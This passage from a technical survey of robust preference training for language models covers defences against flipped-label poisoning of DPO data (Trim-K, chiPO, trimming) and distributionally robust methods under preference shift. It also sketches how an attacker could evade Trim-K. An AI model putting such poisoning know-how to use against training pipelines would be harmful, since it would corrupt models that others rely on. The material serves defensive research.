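The other half of the method comes from χPO, a variant of DPO. DPO uses log u, where u is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's, while χPO uses u + log u. The extra term grows quickly when the policy makes a response far more probable than the reference did, which discourages large shifts toward responses with little supporting data. This acts as a form of pessimism, so the guarantee requires the data to cover only one comparison policy. Because the squared loss is bounded, Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee for general policy classes, including neural networks,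 whereas earlier results on adversarial labels needed linear models. Training doesn't require α as an input.

Their adversary is much weaker than the contractor. Huber's mixture model applies to each label separately, and the arbitrary distribution may differ from pair to pair, so the model also covers bounded instance-dependent noise. But no pair's win rate can move by more than α. The contractor reversed 500 of the labels on his 1,000 chosen pairs, whereas under this model with α = 0.5% he could change only about five.

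### Removing the pairs on which a flip would matter most

Both trimmed likelihood and the squared loss react to labels that look surprising. Yang and colleagues instead calculate how much damage a flip could do in each pair, whether or not the label looks suspicious. Their Trim-K method applies to DPO with log-linear policies when an attacker can flip at most K labels.

Let v_i be the difference between the features of the winning and losing responses in pair i. The gradient of the DPO loss for this pair is −βσ(−z_i)v_i. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both v_i and z_i, which gives βσ(z_i)v_i. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

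βσ(z_i)v_i + βσ(−z_i)v_i = βv_i,

because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The current weights have dropped out. A flip shifts the pair's gradient by the same vector at every stage of training, so the learner can calculate its size, s_i = β‖v_i‖, before training begins. The size is also the same for a flipped pair as for a clean one, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot disguise which pairs matter. The identity itself comes from an earlier 2026 paper that used it to construct attacks.

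Trim-K ranks the pairs by s_i, removes the K highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without identifying which labels were flipped. A softer version keeps the top K pairs but weights the pair with rank r by exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With K = 500 and τ = 200, the top-ranked pair has a weight of 0.08 and the 500th a weight of 0.995.

The main theorem compares the gradient of Trim-K on the attacked file with the gradient of plain DPO on the original file. For every choice of at most K flips, the difference is no larger than

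(bias from trimming) + K·δ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the pairs that remain. The second term covers flips that survive, since the attacker may have chosen pairs that Trim-K kept. The first term exists even without an attack, because the removed pairs also contained information. It equals K/N times the difference between the average clean gradients of the kept and removed pairs. Yang and colleagues bound it by (Kδ + the sum of the K highest scores)/N.

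With this explicit bound, the guarantee for Trim-K is never better than the corresponding one for plain DPO. Without any defence, K flips can move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. The bound for Trim-K contains the same quantity and adds two terms to it. Suppose β = 1, and 500 of 100,000 pairs have a score of 1.8 while the others have a score of 0.6:

| Upper bound on the gradient error, K = 500 | Plain DPO | Trim-K |
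|---|---|---|
| From flips that survive | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| From trimming | 0 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.009 | 0.015 |

Trim-K can still help, because the actual trimming bias may be far below its bound. If the removed pairs point in many different directions, their gradients largely cancel and removing them changes little. With an actual trimming bias of 0.002, the total would be 0.005, well below plain DPO's worst case. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank defences. In their tests, hard trimming helps most when the flips fall on the highest-scoring pairs.

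A limit on the gradient error also limits how far the trained weights can drift from those of clean DPO, however long training runs. The distance is at most the gradient error divided by the loss's lowest curvature, μ. The theorem assumes full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point, weights that stay within a bounded region, and kept pairs that cover every direction in which training moves the weights. In the example, if training uses 384 features, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, μ is at most 0.00023. The bound is then at least 64, enough to change a kept pair's margin by 38, so it excludes very little. Adding a penalty λ on distance from the reference weights raises the curvature to μ + λ, but it also pulls the model away from what clean DPO would have learned. If λ is very large, the weights barely move from the reference, so the model resists the attack but learns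 almost nothing.

The score measures how far apart the two responses are, but does not account for how many other pairs cover the same direction. In the example by Zhu and colleagues, the data contain thousands of comparisons between a₁ and a₂ but only one between a₂ and a₃. The feature differences, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), have the same length, so every pair has the same score, although flipping the single comparison would do far more harm than flipping any of the others. If Trim-K happened to remove that comparison, it would defeat the attack but also remove the only evidence about the first weight, and the assumption about covered directions would fail.

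If the true number of flips exceeds the learner's K, the guarantee no longer applies, and if K is too high, the method needlessly discards useful pairs. The analysis does not cover an attacker who can rewrite responses as well as labels, because such an attacker can change the feature differences on which the scores depend. The attacker could enlarge the feature differences of worthless pairs so that Trim-K removes them and keeps the flipped ones.

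## How is a model trained for preferences that differ from those in its data?

The company could undo its contractor's edits by restoring the original file, but no file yet records what customers abroad want. Methods for distribution shift don't try to guess the new preferences. They look for a policy that does tolerably well for every population within some distance of the annotators, by solving

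min over θ of max over {P : D(P, P_train) ≤ ρ} of E_P[log(1 + e^(−z))].

θ stands for the policy's weights, and D measures the distance between two distributions. The inner maximum runs over the ambiguity set, also called a ball.

If the customers' preferences lie inside the ball, the policy's expected loss on them cannot exceed the maximum, because the maximum is taken over the whole ball. This guarantee does not cover preferences outside the ball.

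### What the distance measure allows

Suppose the warm reply won in 80% of the company's pairs and the policy has a loss of 0.2 on each of them. The blunt reply won in the other 20%, where the policy's loss is 1.2. The worst case gives more weight to the blunt-reply pairs, but how much more depends on D. With a radius of 0.1:

| Distance measure | Share of blunt-reply pairs in the worst case | Average loss |
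|---|---|---|
| No shift | 20% | 0.40 |
| Total variation | 30% | 0.50 |
| χ² divergence | 33% | 0.53 |
| KL divergence | 40% | 0.60 |

The χ² divergence is the average squared deviation of P/P_train from 1 under P_train. A radius of 0.1 means something different for each measure, so radii from papers that use different measures are not comparable.

KL and χ² balls around a dataset contain only reweighted versions of it. If no annotator ever saw a one-sentence reply, no finite radius adds one. Total variation would in principle allow new pairs, but the algorithm described below only reweights the data. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains that KL-type measures compare two densities point by point. The Wasserstein distance is based on optimal transport, which SelectiveRM uses to match labels to predictions. In a Wasserstein ball, the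 worst case can move a pair to a nearby one that nobody collected, and longer moves use up more of the radius. The learner has to define "nearby", which for text usually means close together in a network's internal representation.

### Turning the worst case into a loss

Searching over all distributions in a ball looks hopeless, but duality replaces the search with a single unknown number. For the KL ball, give distance a price τ and maximise

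E_P[ℓ] − τ(KL(P ‖ P_train) − ρ).

The best response gives pair i a weight proportional to e^(ℓ_i/τ), where ℓ_i is its loss. Substituting these weights back leaves

min over τ > 0 of { τρ + τ log[(1/n) Σ e^(ℓ_i/τ)] }.

In the example the best price is about 1.04, so each blunt-reply pair counts 2.6 times as much as a warm-reply pair.

The Wasserstein version also has a price, γ, but now it applies to moving individual pairs. Jian and Yang use the standard result that the worst-case loss equals

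min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σ max over u of [ℓ(u) − γc(u, u_i)] },

where c(u, u_i) is the cost of turning the recorded pair u_i into u. Each pair moves to wherever the increase in loss most exceeds the cost of getting there.

For small radii there is a simpler approximation. Moving a pair a short distance raises its loss by at most that distance times the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pair. If the root-mean-square distance may not exceed ρ, the worst case moves the most sensitive pairs furthest and raises the average loss by about

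ρ · √((1/n) Σ ‖∇_u ℓ(u_i)‖²).

A learner can therefore approximate a Wasserstein ball by adding this penalty to the ordinary loss.

### Letting the whole distribution shift

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* puts one ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Its Wasserstein method, WDPO, adds the gradient penalty to the DPO loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is σ(−z) times the gradient of the margin, so the penalty is largest for pairs that the policy fits badly or whose margin is sensitive to small changes in the text. Text is discrete, so the calculation needs a continuous substitute such as token embeddings. Labels are also discrete, and a penalty on embeddings alone does not protect against reversed preferences.

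The KL method, KLDPO, computes every pair's loss, weights the pairs in proportion to e^(ℓ_i/τ), takes a gradient step and repeats. It fixes the temperature τ instead of the ball's radius, so the radius changes as the losses change during training. The experiments with larger models used temperatures of 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.005, raising a pair's loss by 0.05 multiplies its weight by about 22,000, so a few high-loss pairs would dominate each step.

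For log-linear policies, the paper bounds the distance between the weights learned from n pairs and the best robust weights by a constant times n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. The slower rate comes from the proof technique, which first shows that the robust loss on the sample is within about n^(−1/2) of the population's robust loss. It then uses the curvature of the loss to convert this gap into a distance between weights, which requires taking a square root and so gives n^(−1/4).

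*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) points out a gap in this argument. The argument shows that sample and population losses are close for any policy fixed in advance, but then applies this result to a policy that training selected using the same sample. Such a policy tends to have a lower loss on that sample than in the population, so the proof needs a bound that holds for all policies at once. With that bound, the squared error is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs. Under further technical conditions, the paper improves this to d/n, the rate for non-robust training. Duality helps here too, because the proof has to control the gradient across the values of only one extra number. With 100 features and 100,000 pairs, the improvement lowers the typical error from about 0.18 to 0.03,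 ignoring constants.

These rates describe how quickly the learned policy approaches the one that robust training would find with unlimited data. They don't show whether that policy suits the customers abroad.

The proofs also assume that every distribution in the ball covers every direction in feature space, which limits the radius. If only 4% of pairs carry information about some feature, a distribution that omits all of them has a KL divergence of 0.041 from the original. The assumption therefore fails for any KL ball with a larger radius.

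Sahu and Wells's own method, DRO-REBEL, replaces the logistic loss with a regression. In each round the current policy π_t writes two responses, A and B, to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The loss is

((1/η)[log(π_θ(A)/π_t(A)) − log(π_θ(B)/π_t(B))] − [r(A) − r(B)])²,

where η is a step size, and training minimises its worst case over a Wasserstein, KL or χ² ball. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so DRO-REBEL's bounds avoid the exponential factor that the logistic loss brings into the analysis of WDPO. In exchange, the coverage assumption has to hold in every round. This becomes harder as the policy grows more certain, because its two responses then look increasingly alike.

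The method also needs a reward model, and one fitted to the annotators' preferences will still score replies by those preferences. Sahu and Wells report that DRO-REBEL beats earlier robust and non-robust methods under unseen mixtures of preferences. However, DRO-REBEL trains on fresh responses and WDPO does not, so some of its lead over WDPO may come from those responses rather than from the ball.

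The clearest test of WDPO and KLDPO uses GPT-2 and an artificial reward that mixes fear and anger. The training labels come from a mixture with 10% of the weight on anger, and the evaluation gradually increases that weight. DPO does best near the training mixture but gets worse as the weight on anger grows, while WDPO and KLDPO stay fairly stable. In a second test, Llama-3.2-1B is trained on pairs of quality ratings, and both methods beat DPO on all five ratings used for evaluation, including three not used in training.

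The third test is harder to interpret. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on instruction following and 3% on hard mathematics after DPO, against 72–75% and 22–24% after KLDPO. But in Jian and Yang's experiments, the same starting model scored 75% and 20% after plain DPO. The comparison is rough because they used different prompts and training settings, but it suggests that the first DPO run was unusually poor and that KLDPO mainly avoided the same damage. On a third benchmark, which tests multi-step reasoning, KLDPO scored 34–36% and DPO scored 44%.

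### Letting the prompts shift

To guard against new kinds of prompts, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* applies the worst case twice, first when fitting the reward model and then when optimising the policy. It also has a one-step version for DPO. For the reward model, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs and compute their losses.
2. Find the weights within total variation ρ of equal weights that make the weighted loss highest.
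3. Update the model using the weighted gradient.

The second step is solved by moving a total weight of ρ from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 64 with ρ = 0.2, about 13 pairs lose all or most of their weight and one pair ends up with 22% of the total. At ρ = 1, that pair has all of it. Although the paper describes the shift as one in prompts, the algorithm reweights whole records, so a pair can gain weight because its label is badly fitted as well as because its prompt is unusual.

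The worst pair in a small batch is also a poor estimate of the worst case in the full dataset, and the error shrinks only like √(log n/n) in the batch size n. In the theory for linear rewards, bringing the robust loss within ε of its minimum takes about 1/ε² steps with about 1/ε² pairs each, ignoring logarithms. The total number of pairs N therefore grows like 1/ε⁴, which is again an N^(−1/4) rate, this time for the loss rather than the weights. Robust DPO with log-linear policies has the same requirement.

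The main experiment trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs and tested the reward model on RewardBench, whose tasks differ from the training data. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Radius ρ | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
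| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as its standard error. Reasoning scores improved more, but scores on harder chat fell. At ρ = 0.4, one run still scored between 71% and 85% on every reasoning subset, so the average is probably low because some runs failed completely. Training that relies heavily on one pair per batch could easily become unstable in this way.

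The robust version of DPO tolerated larger radii. Its accuracy on MT-Bench, another new dataset, rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. On the distribution it was trained on, accuracy also rose steadily, from 60.9% with plain DPO to 64.5% at ρ = 1. Protection against shift should normally lower accuracy when there is no shift, so extra emphasis on difficult pairs may simply have made this training run more effective.

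### Letting only the labels shift

A joint ball lets the worst case put weight on prompts that hardly anyone will ever type. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues that defending against these makes training needlessly cautious. Its method, DPO-PRO, puts a separate small ball around each pair's label probability. If q is the recorded probability that A beats B, the worst case may choose any p with

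(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst p lies at one end of the interval. If the policy favours A, it is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), and if the policy favours B, the sign changes. (Probabilities below 0 or above 1 are cut off.) No approximation is necessary, and the result is the DPO loss plus

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |z|.

This penalises confidence, most strongly on pairs where opinion is evenly split. For the pair that A won in 68% of labels, it has the following effect:

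| Radius ρ | Fitted win rate for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 68% | 0.75 |
| 0.008 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 0.03 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 0.15 or more | 50% | 0 |

At ρ = 0.1, the policy treats any win rate between 35% and 65% as a tie.

If a pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the ball shrinks to a point and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. The method therefore needs several votes per pair, repeated judgements from a model, or scores from a reward model. With single labels, 1 can be replaced by, say, 0.95, but this treats every pair as equally uncertain. The paper proves that its gradient for the robust loss is unbiased but gives no rate in n.

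Its first experiment trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback with probabilities from a reward model, then mixed each probability with its reverse. With no mixing, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.008 beat the dataset's preferred responses 32.6% of the time, compared with 29.8% for DPO. With 30% reversed, it won 27.8% of the time and DPO 28.2%, contrary to the paper's statement that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 won 24.1% and DPO 21.8%.

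This pattern makes sense because reversing 30% of preferences turns a true rate of 0.90 into 0.66, and the ball with ρ = 0.1 covers only 0.51 to 0.81. The true rate lies outside the ball, and DPO-PRO trains the policy for 0.51, which is even further from the true rate than 0.66. When 60% of preferences are reversed, the majority preference flips, so a policy that learns less from the data makes fewer mistakes.

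The second experiment used data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that runs a phone-based health programme for mothers. A Llama 3 model wrote rules for deciding who should get a call from a health worker, and another model judged the outcomes. To estimate q, the researchers queried this judge ten times on each of the 9,500 training pairs. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Noise cannot add information about the right rule, so DPO-PRO's large improvement is probably due in part to chance or to the judge. One example does show the intended caution. When asked to favour young and elderly people, the DPO model also prioritised people with low incomes, while the DPO-PRO model left income out.

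### Letting the mix of groups shift

If the learner knows which group each annotator belongs to, the ambiguity set can consist of different mixes of those groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise

max over α of Σ α_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the DPO loss for group g and the weights α add up to one. (They abbreviate their method GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.) At each step the algorithm picks a group at random, draws one of its pairs, multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηℓ) and rescales all the weights. It then updates the policy, scaling the gradient by the group's new weight. A group with persistently high losses thus gains influence.

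In the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes, mixed 80 to 20, ordinary training fits A's overall win rate of 68%. If the group shares can shift by up to 10 percentage points, the worst mix for a policy that favours A is 70 to 30, and robust training fits 62%. If they can shift by 30 points or more, robust training fits 50%, where both groups have the same loss.

In the new market the proportions are reversed and A wins only 32% of the time:

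| Fitted win rate for A | Loss at home | Loss abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (ordinary training) | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 50% (robust training, wide ball) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 32% (trained on the new market) | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Robust training removes most of the extra loss abroad and modestly increases the loss at home. But the policy never learns to favour B, however large the radius, because the ball always also contains the original population. To learn that B is now the better choice, the learner would need information about the new customers.

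### Letting several levels shift at once

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, combines the last three ideas. Every training step has three stages:

1. Move each prompt's embedding a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Increase the weights of the groups with high losses, keeping the mix within a set total variation distance of the original.
3. Update the policy on the altered prompts with the new group weights.

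The protection against label shift is already built into the loss, which allows a share ρ_S of each pair's label probability to flip. This turns the DPO loss into ℓ(z) + ρ_S · max(z, 0). The new loss is lowest at a margin z of log((1 − ρ_S)/ρ_S), or about 2.9 for ρ_S = 0.05 and 1.4 for ρ_S = 0.2. For positive margins, it is the same as the loss of cDPO, the label-smoothing method described earlier. Unlike DPO-PRO, it works with a single label per pair, but it cannot distinguish close preferences from clear ones.

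For log-linear policies, the bound on the error in the weights shrinks as n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If that group supplies 3% of 100,000 pairs, the bound is 2.4 times as large as it would be with n_min at 100,000. The theorem assumes a fixed penalty for moving a prompt, so it does not cover the exact ball, where the radius is chosen instead.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on emotional texts. They changed the mix of six groups, replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, or raised the weight of anger in the reward from 20% to 80%. The average accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B over three runs were:

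| | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% | 82.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| TPO, all levels | 87.0% | 84.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% |

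The full method does best in every case, but its parts do not consistently help most against the shifts they are meant for. When preferences change, protection for prompts helps more than protection for labels. When the mix of groups changes, all three parts help about equally. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general regularisation, which would help against many kinds of shift.

The differences are smaller with Llama-3.2-1B. Under all three shifts together, DPO scored 87.4%, TPO 88.3% and WDPO 86.7%. WDPO also averaged slightly lower than DPO on a set of general benchmarks, at 28.0% against 28.3%. These results support WDPO less strongly than its original evaluation did.

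### Choosing the radius

Kuhn and colleagues note that the ball can shrink as data accumulate, so that robust training eventually becomes ordinary training, which makes sense when the concern is sampling error. The theorem behind WDPO's gradient penalty also assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. But collecting more labels at home does not reduce the difference between two countries' tastes, so a radius chosen for sampling error will eventually be too small to cover that difference.

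In practice, researchers try several radii. Jian and Yang chose theirs by accuracy on a validation set with the same groups, prompts and preferences as the training data, which only shows how a radius performs when none of these shift. They list the choice of radii as a limitation and find that the label radius matters most, with moderate values improving accuracy and large ones reducing it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* calls 0.2 optimal for its reward models based on the benchmark scores themselves, which a company would not have before launch.

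The radius may have to be large. In the new market, the mix of tastes changes from 80–20 to 20–80, which is a total variation distance of 0.6, a KL divergence of 0.83 or a χ² divergence of 2.25. A radius of 0.6 in total variation reduced the Gemma reward model's average accuracy from 72% to 56%. A ball small enough for stable training may therefore be too small to contain the real shift.

Even when training is stable, a model trained with a large uncertainty ball learns only weak preferences. The ball contains populations with opposite tastes, so any strong preference will have a high loss on one of them. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss therefore stays close to the reference model.

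Restricting the ball to labels or groups only partly solves this problem. With a label ball, training no longer wastes effort on improbable prompts, but DPO-PRO still lets every pair's label probability move against the policy at the same time. Real populations have more consistent tastes. Customers who like blunt replies will like them in most conversations, and they won't disagree with the policy on every question. A ball over group mixes preserves this consistency because it combines only tastes that real annotators have, and the company can estimate its radius from what it knows about its future customers. However, the company must know who belongs to which group, and if none of its annotators shares the new customers' taste, no mix of groups will include it.

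## Why do protection against shift and protection against corruption weight the data in opposite ways?

The two kinds of method weight the data in opposite ways because they make opposite assumptions about why a policy fits some preference pairs badly. Suppose a policy has a loss of 0.2 on one pair and 2.0 on another. KLDPO, which trains for a shifted population, gives most of the weight to the pair with the higher loss, whereas trimmed likelihood and ROPO, which guard against bad labels, discard that pair first.

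### The worst and the best nearby distribution

In their review of the two fields, Blanchet and colleagues derive two training rules from the difference in timing described earlier. Under shift the learner has to commit first, and so prepares for the worst distribution near the data:

min over θ of max over Q near P_train of E_Q[ℓ].

Under contamination the learner moves last, and can look for a plausible repair of the damaged data and fit the model to that:

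min over θ of min over Q near P_train of E_Q[ℓ].

Blanchet and colleagues call the set of possible repairs a rectification set. The inner minimum picks the repair the model can fit best. This choice is optimistic because it assumes the corruption made the data harder to fit.

With KL divergence and a penalty τ on distance, the worst case multiplies a pair's weight by e^(ℓ/τ), and the best case multiplies it by e^(−ℓ/τ). For losses of 0.2 and 2.0 and τ = 1, worst-case training gives the harder pair about 6 times (e^1.8) the weight of the easier one, while best-case training gives it about one sixth. Within a KL radius of 0.1, the worst case raised the share of blunt-reply pairs in the company's file from 20% to 40%, and the best case would cut it to about 5%.

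For a small radius ρ, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus √(2ρ · Var(ℓ)), where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the losses across pairs. The best-case loss is roughly the average minus the same term. Worst-case training therefore favours a policy that fits all pairs about equally well, while best-case training favours one that fits most pairs well, even if that means fitting a few very badly.

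Best-case weighting can reproduce familiar robust estimators. The mean of some numbers y_i is the θ that minimises Σ(θ − y_i)². If the learner can also choose a weight ω_i for each squared term, subject to Σ1/ω_i = n², the best weights are inversely proportional to |θ − y_i|. Substituting them turns the objective into (Σ|θ − y_i|)²/n², which the median minimises.

A repair can also move data points instead of reweighting them. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and colleagues) uses a transport cost that grows more slowly than distance. If the cost is the square root of the distance, moving one point 100 units costs 10, while moving 100 points one unit each costs 100. The lowest-cost repair therefore brings back a few distant points and leaves the others in place. If the cost is the squared distance, the same moves cost 10,000 and 100, so the repair would shift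 clean points along with the outliers.

### What a high loss can mean

A loss of 2.0 means the policy gives the recorded label a probability of e^(−2), or 14%. The annotator may have clicked the wrong reply, or may belong to a group whose taste the policy has not learned. Extra weight helps if the annotator belongs to such a group, since other members will have similar preferences and the policy can learn them, but a wrong click gives it nothing to learn.

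We can't tell from the loss alone which explanation is right. Suppose 14% is the chance that an attentive annotator would prefer this reply. The label is wrong with probability 62% if annotators misclick 20% of the time, but only 6% if they misclick 1% of the time, although the loss is 2.0 in both cases. If the 14% is wrong because the policy fits some group poorly, this calculation no longer applies.

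Trimming with a 20% budget would remove all of the company's blunt-reply pairs, including the only evidence about what customers abroad want. KLDPO would double the pairs' share even if tired annotators had produced every one. To choose between the two methods, the company needs information from outside the loss, such as who gave each label or whether that person would give it again.

### One comparison under five rules

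Return to the comparison that A won in 68% of labels, with up to 20% of the labels in doubt. If the true win rate is p and the model predicts s, the expected log loss is

−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

A total variation of 0.2 lets p range from 0.48 to 0.88. In worst-case training, when the prediction s is above 0.5, votes for B have a higher loss than votes for A, so the worst p is 0.48 and the loss falls as s moves down towards 0.5. When s is below 0.5, the worst p is 0.88 and the loss falls as s moves up. The best prediction is therefore 0.50, where both labels have the same loss and reweighting them can't raise it.

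In best-case training, the learner chooses p as well as s. For any p, the best prediction is s = p. The remaining loss is the entropy of p, which is lowest when p is furthest from 1/2. That gives 0.88. In effect, the learner turns 20 votes for B into votes for A.

Trimming instead deletes those 20 votes, which leaves 68/80 = 0.85, the best case under Huber's mixture model. The correction for random flips does not identify which labels are wrong and gives (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.80, as before.

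| Rule | Predicted win rate for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.50 | 0 |
| No correction | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Random-flip correction at 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Trimming 20% | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Best case | 0.88 | 1.99 |

Best-case training can be less accurate than ordinary training. If an attacker changed 20 votes from B to A, the true rate is 0.48, and the best-case prediction is wrong by 40 points while ordinary training is wrong by 20. Best-case training assumes that corruption makes the data harder to fit, but this attack made it easier.

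Blanchet and colleagues cite a guarantee for best-case estimation of a mean. It applies when extreme values are rare in the clean data and the rectification set contains only distributions whose mean barely changes when a small share of the data is removed. The error is then of order ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n), where ε is the contaminated share, and no method can improve on this order. But the bound omits a constant factor, so it does not rule out a 40-point error when ε is 0.2.

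Best-case problems are also harder to solve, because they are usually not convex. In the example, a learner that alternates between repairing the labels and refitting ends at 0.88 if its first prediction is above 0.5, but at 0.48 if its first prediction is below 0.5.

### Outliers in worst-case training

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study worst-case training over divergence balls, which contain only reweighted versions of the data. They prove that any stationary point of this training (where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss. A steeper loss multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that never decreases as that example's loss grows.

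For the logistic loss with a KL penalty coefficient of τ = 1, the extra factor is proportional to e^ℓ = 1 + e^(−z). The size of DPO's gradient with respect to z is σ(−z), which never exceeds 1. Multiplying σ(−z) by 1 + e^(−z) gives e^(−z), the gradient size for the exponential loss. This has no upper limit, so one badly mislabelled pair can outweigh thousands of others.

Hu and colleagues also show that this sensitivity may have little benefit. If a classifier is judged only on whether it is right or wrong, the worst case can only move weight from correct answers to incorrect ones. A classifier with a lower error rate on the training distribution therefore also has a lower worst-case error rate, as long as the worst case is below 100%, and selecting by worst-case accuracy gives the same model as selecting by ordinary accuracy. They conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in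 classification, and they propose restricting the shift to a more structured set, much as a ball over group mixes does. This conclusion is a little too strong for preference learning, because a policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps, which worst-case training changes.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show the damage experimentally in *DORO*. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, with 5,049 training examples, and measured accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Two worst-case methods were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training while the loss fell steadily. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this four more times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, the worst-case methods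 became accurate and stable.

Some of the removed examples may have been hard but correct, and *Contextures* (2025), which presents the same experiment, acknowledges that they were not all outliers. The next test is more convincing because the errors were known. Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. This hardly affected ordinary training but made the worst-case methods much less accurate and stable.

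Their remedy, DORO, combines both kinds of weighting. In every batch, it drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and trains on the worst-case weighting of the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the original data. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar "optimistic" layer to a different robust method. Both methods depend on errors having higher losses than neglected cases, since a neglected group with the highest losses would be dropped first. Li and colleagues also object that DORO's practical algorithm has no error bound, so it may not find the solution its theory describes.

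A method can protect against shift without giving extra weight to high losses. Li and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball, where the worst case moves examples instead of reweighting them. For logistic regression with linear features and fixed labels, the worst-case loss is the ordinary average loss plus ρ‖θ‖, a penalty on the size of the model's parameters that doesn't make any training example more influential. A separate robust estimator handles the corrupted examples, and the combined method comes within order √ε of the best worst-case loss. The conflict over weights therefore arises when the worst case reweights the data, as it does in balls based on KL, χ² and total variation.

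### Is Dr. DPO a worst-case method?

Wu and colleagues present Dr. DPO as optimisation "against worst-case pairwise scenarios". Its objective is

max over Q near P_train of E_Q[h], with h = log σ(z).

In worst-case training the quantity inside the maximum is a loss. Here it is the log-likelihood of the recorded label, which is minus the DPO loss, so the maximum finds the nearby distribution with the lowest loss. With KL divergence, training minimises

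−β′ log[(1/n) Σ e^(−ℓ_i/β′)],

where β′ is a new setting, separate from DPO's β. Each pair has a weight proportional to e^(−ℓ_i/β′). By its formula, then, Dr. DPO is a best-case method.

Wu and colleagues' own example confirms this. They take a clean pair with h = −0.1 and a flipped pair with h = −1.0, and set β′ to 0.1. The weights are about 2.0 for the clean pair and 0.0 for the flipped pair, which lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2. A worst-case distribution, which is what they call the result, cannot have a lower loss than the original data. The true worst case would put all the weight on the flipped pair and raise the total to 2.0.

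The same sign problem affects the paper's theorem, which states that the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution near the data. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above, which limits how well the policy could fit such a distribution but not how badly.

The Dr. DPO paper's explanation of why the method works is still sound. It describes Q as the distribution that ranks the pairs correctly and explains that the weights reduce the influence of incorrect pairs, which is the reasoning behind a rectification set. But the label "distributionally robust" could mislead the company. If the company chose Dr. DPO for its new market, training would give less weight to the annotators who liked blunt replies.

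Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO is already a worst-case method with respect to poor responses. But their argument starts from the usual RLHF objective, which maximizes reward within some KL distance of the reference, again with no adversary choosing a worst case. Their experiments show that a smaller β works better when the reference model learned from poor text, but we would expect this if the policy simply needs to move further from a bad starting point.

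At the recommended setting β′ = 1, minimising Dr. DPO's loss over the full dataset is the same as minimising the sigmoid loss, because e^(−ℓ) = σ(z) and both maximise the average of σ(z). Dr. DPO therefore shares the sigmoid loss's tolerance of random flips and also its weakness. For the comparison that A won in 68% of labels, the fitted win rate goes to 100%, whereas with β′ = 2 it would be 82%.

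Wu and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with Pythia-2.8B, a small model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. They flipped labels at random and measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly and how often GPT-4 preferred its replies to those in the dataset.

| | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
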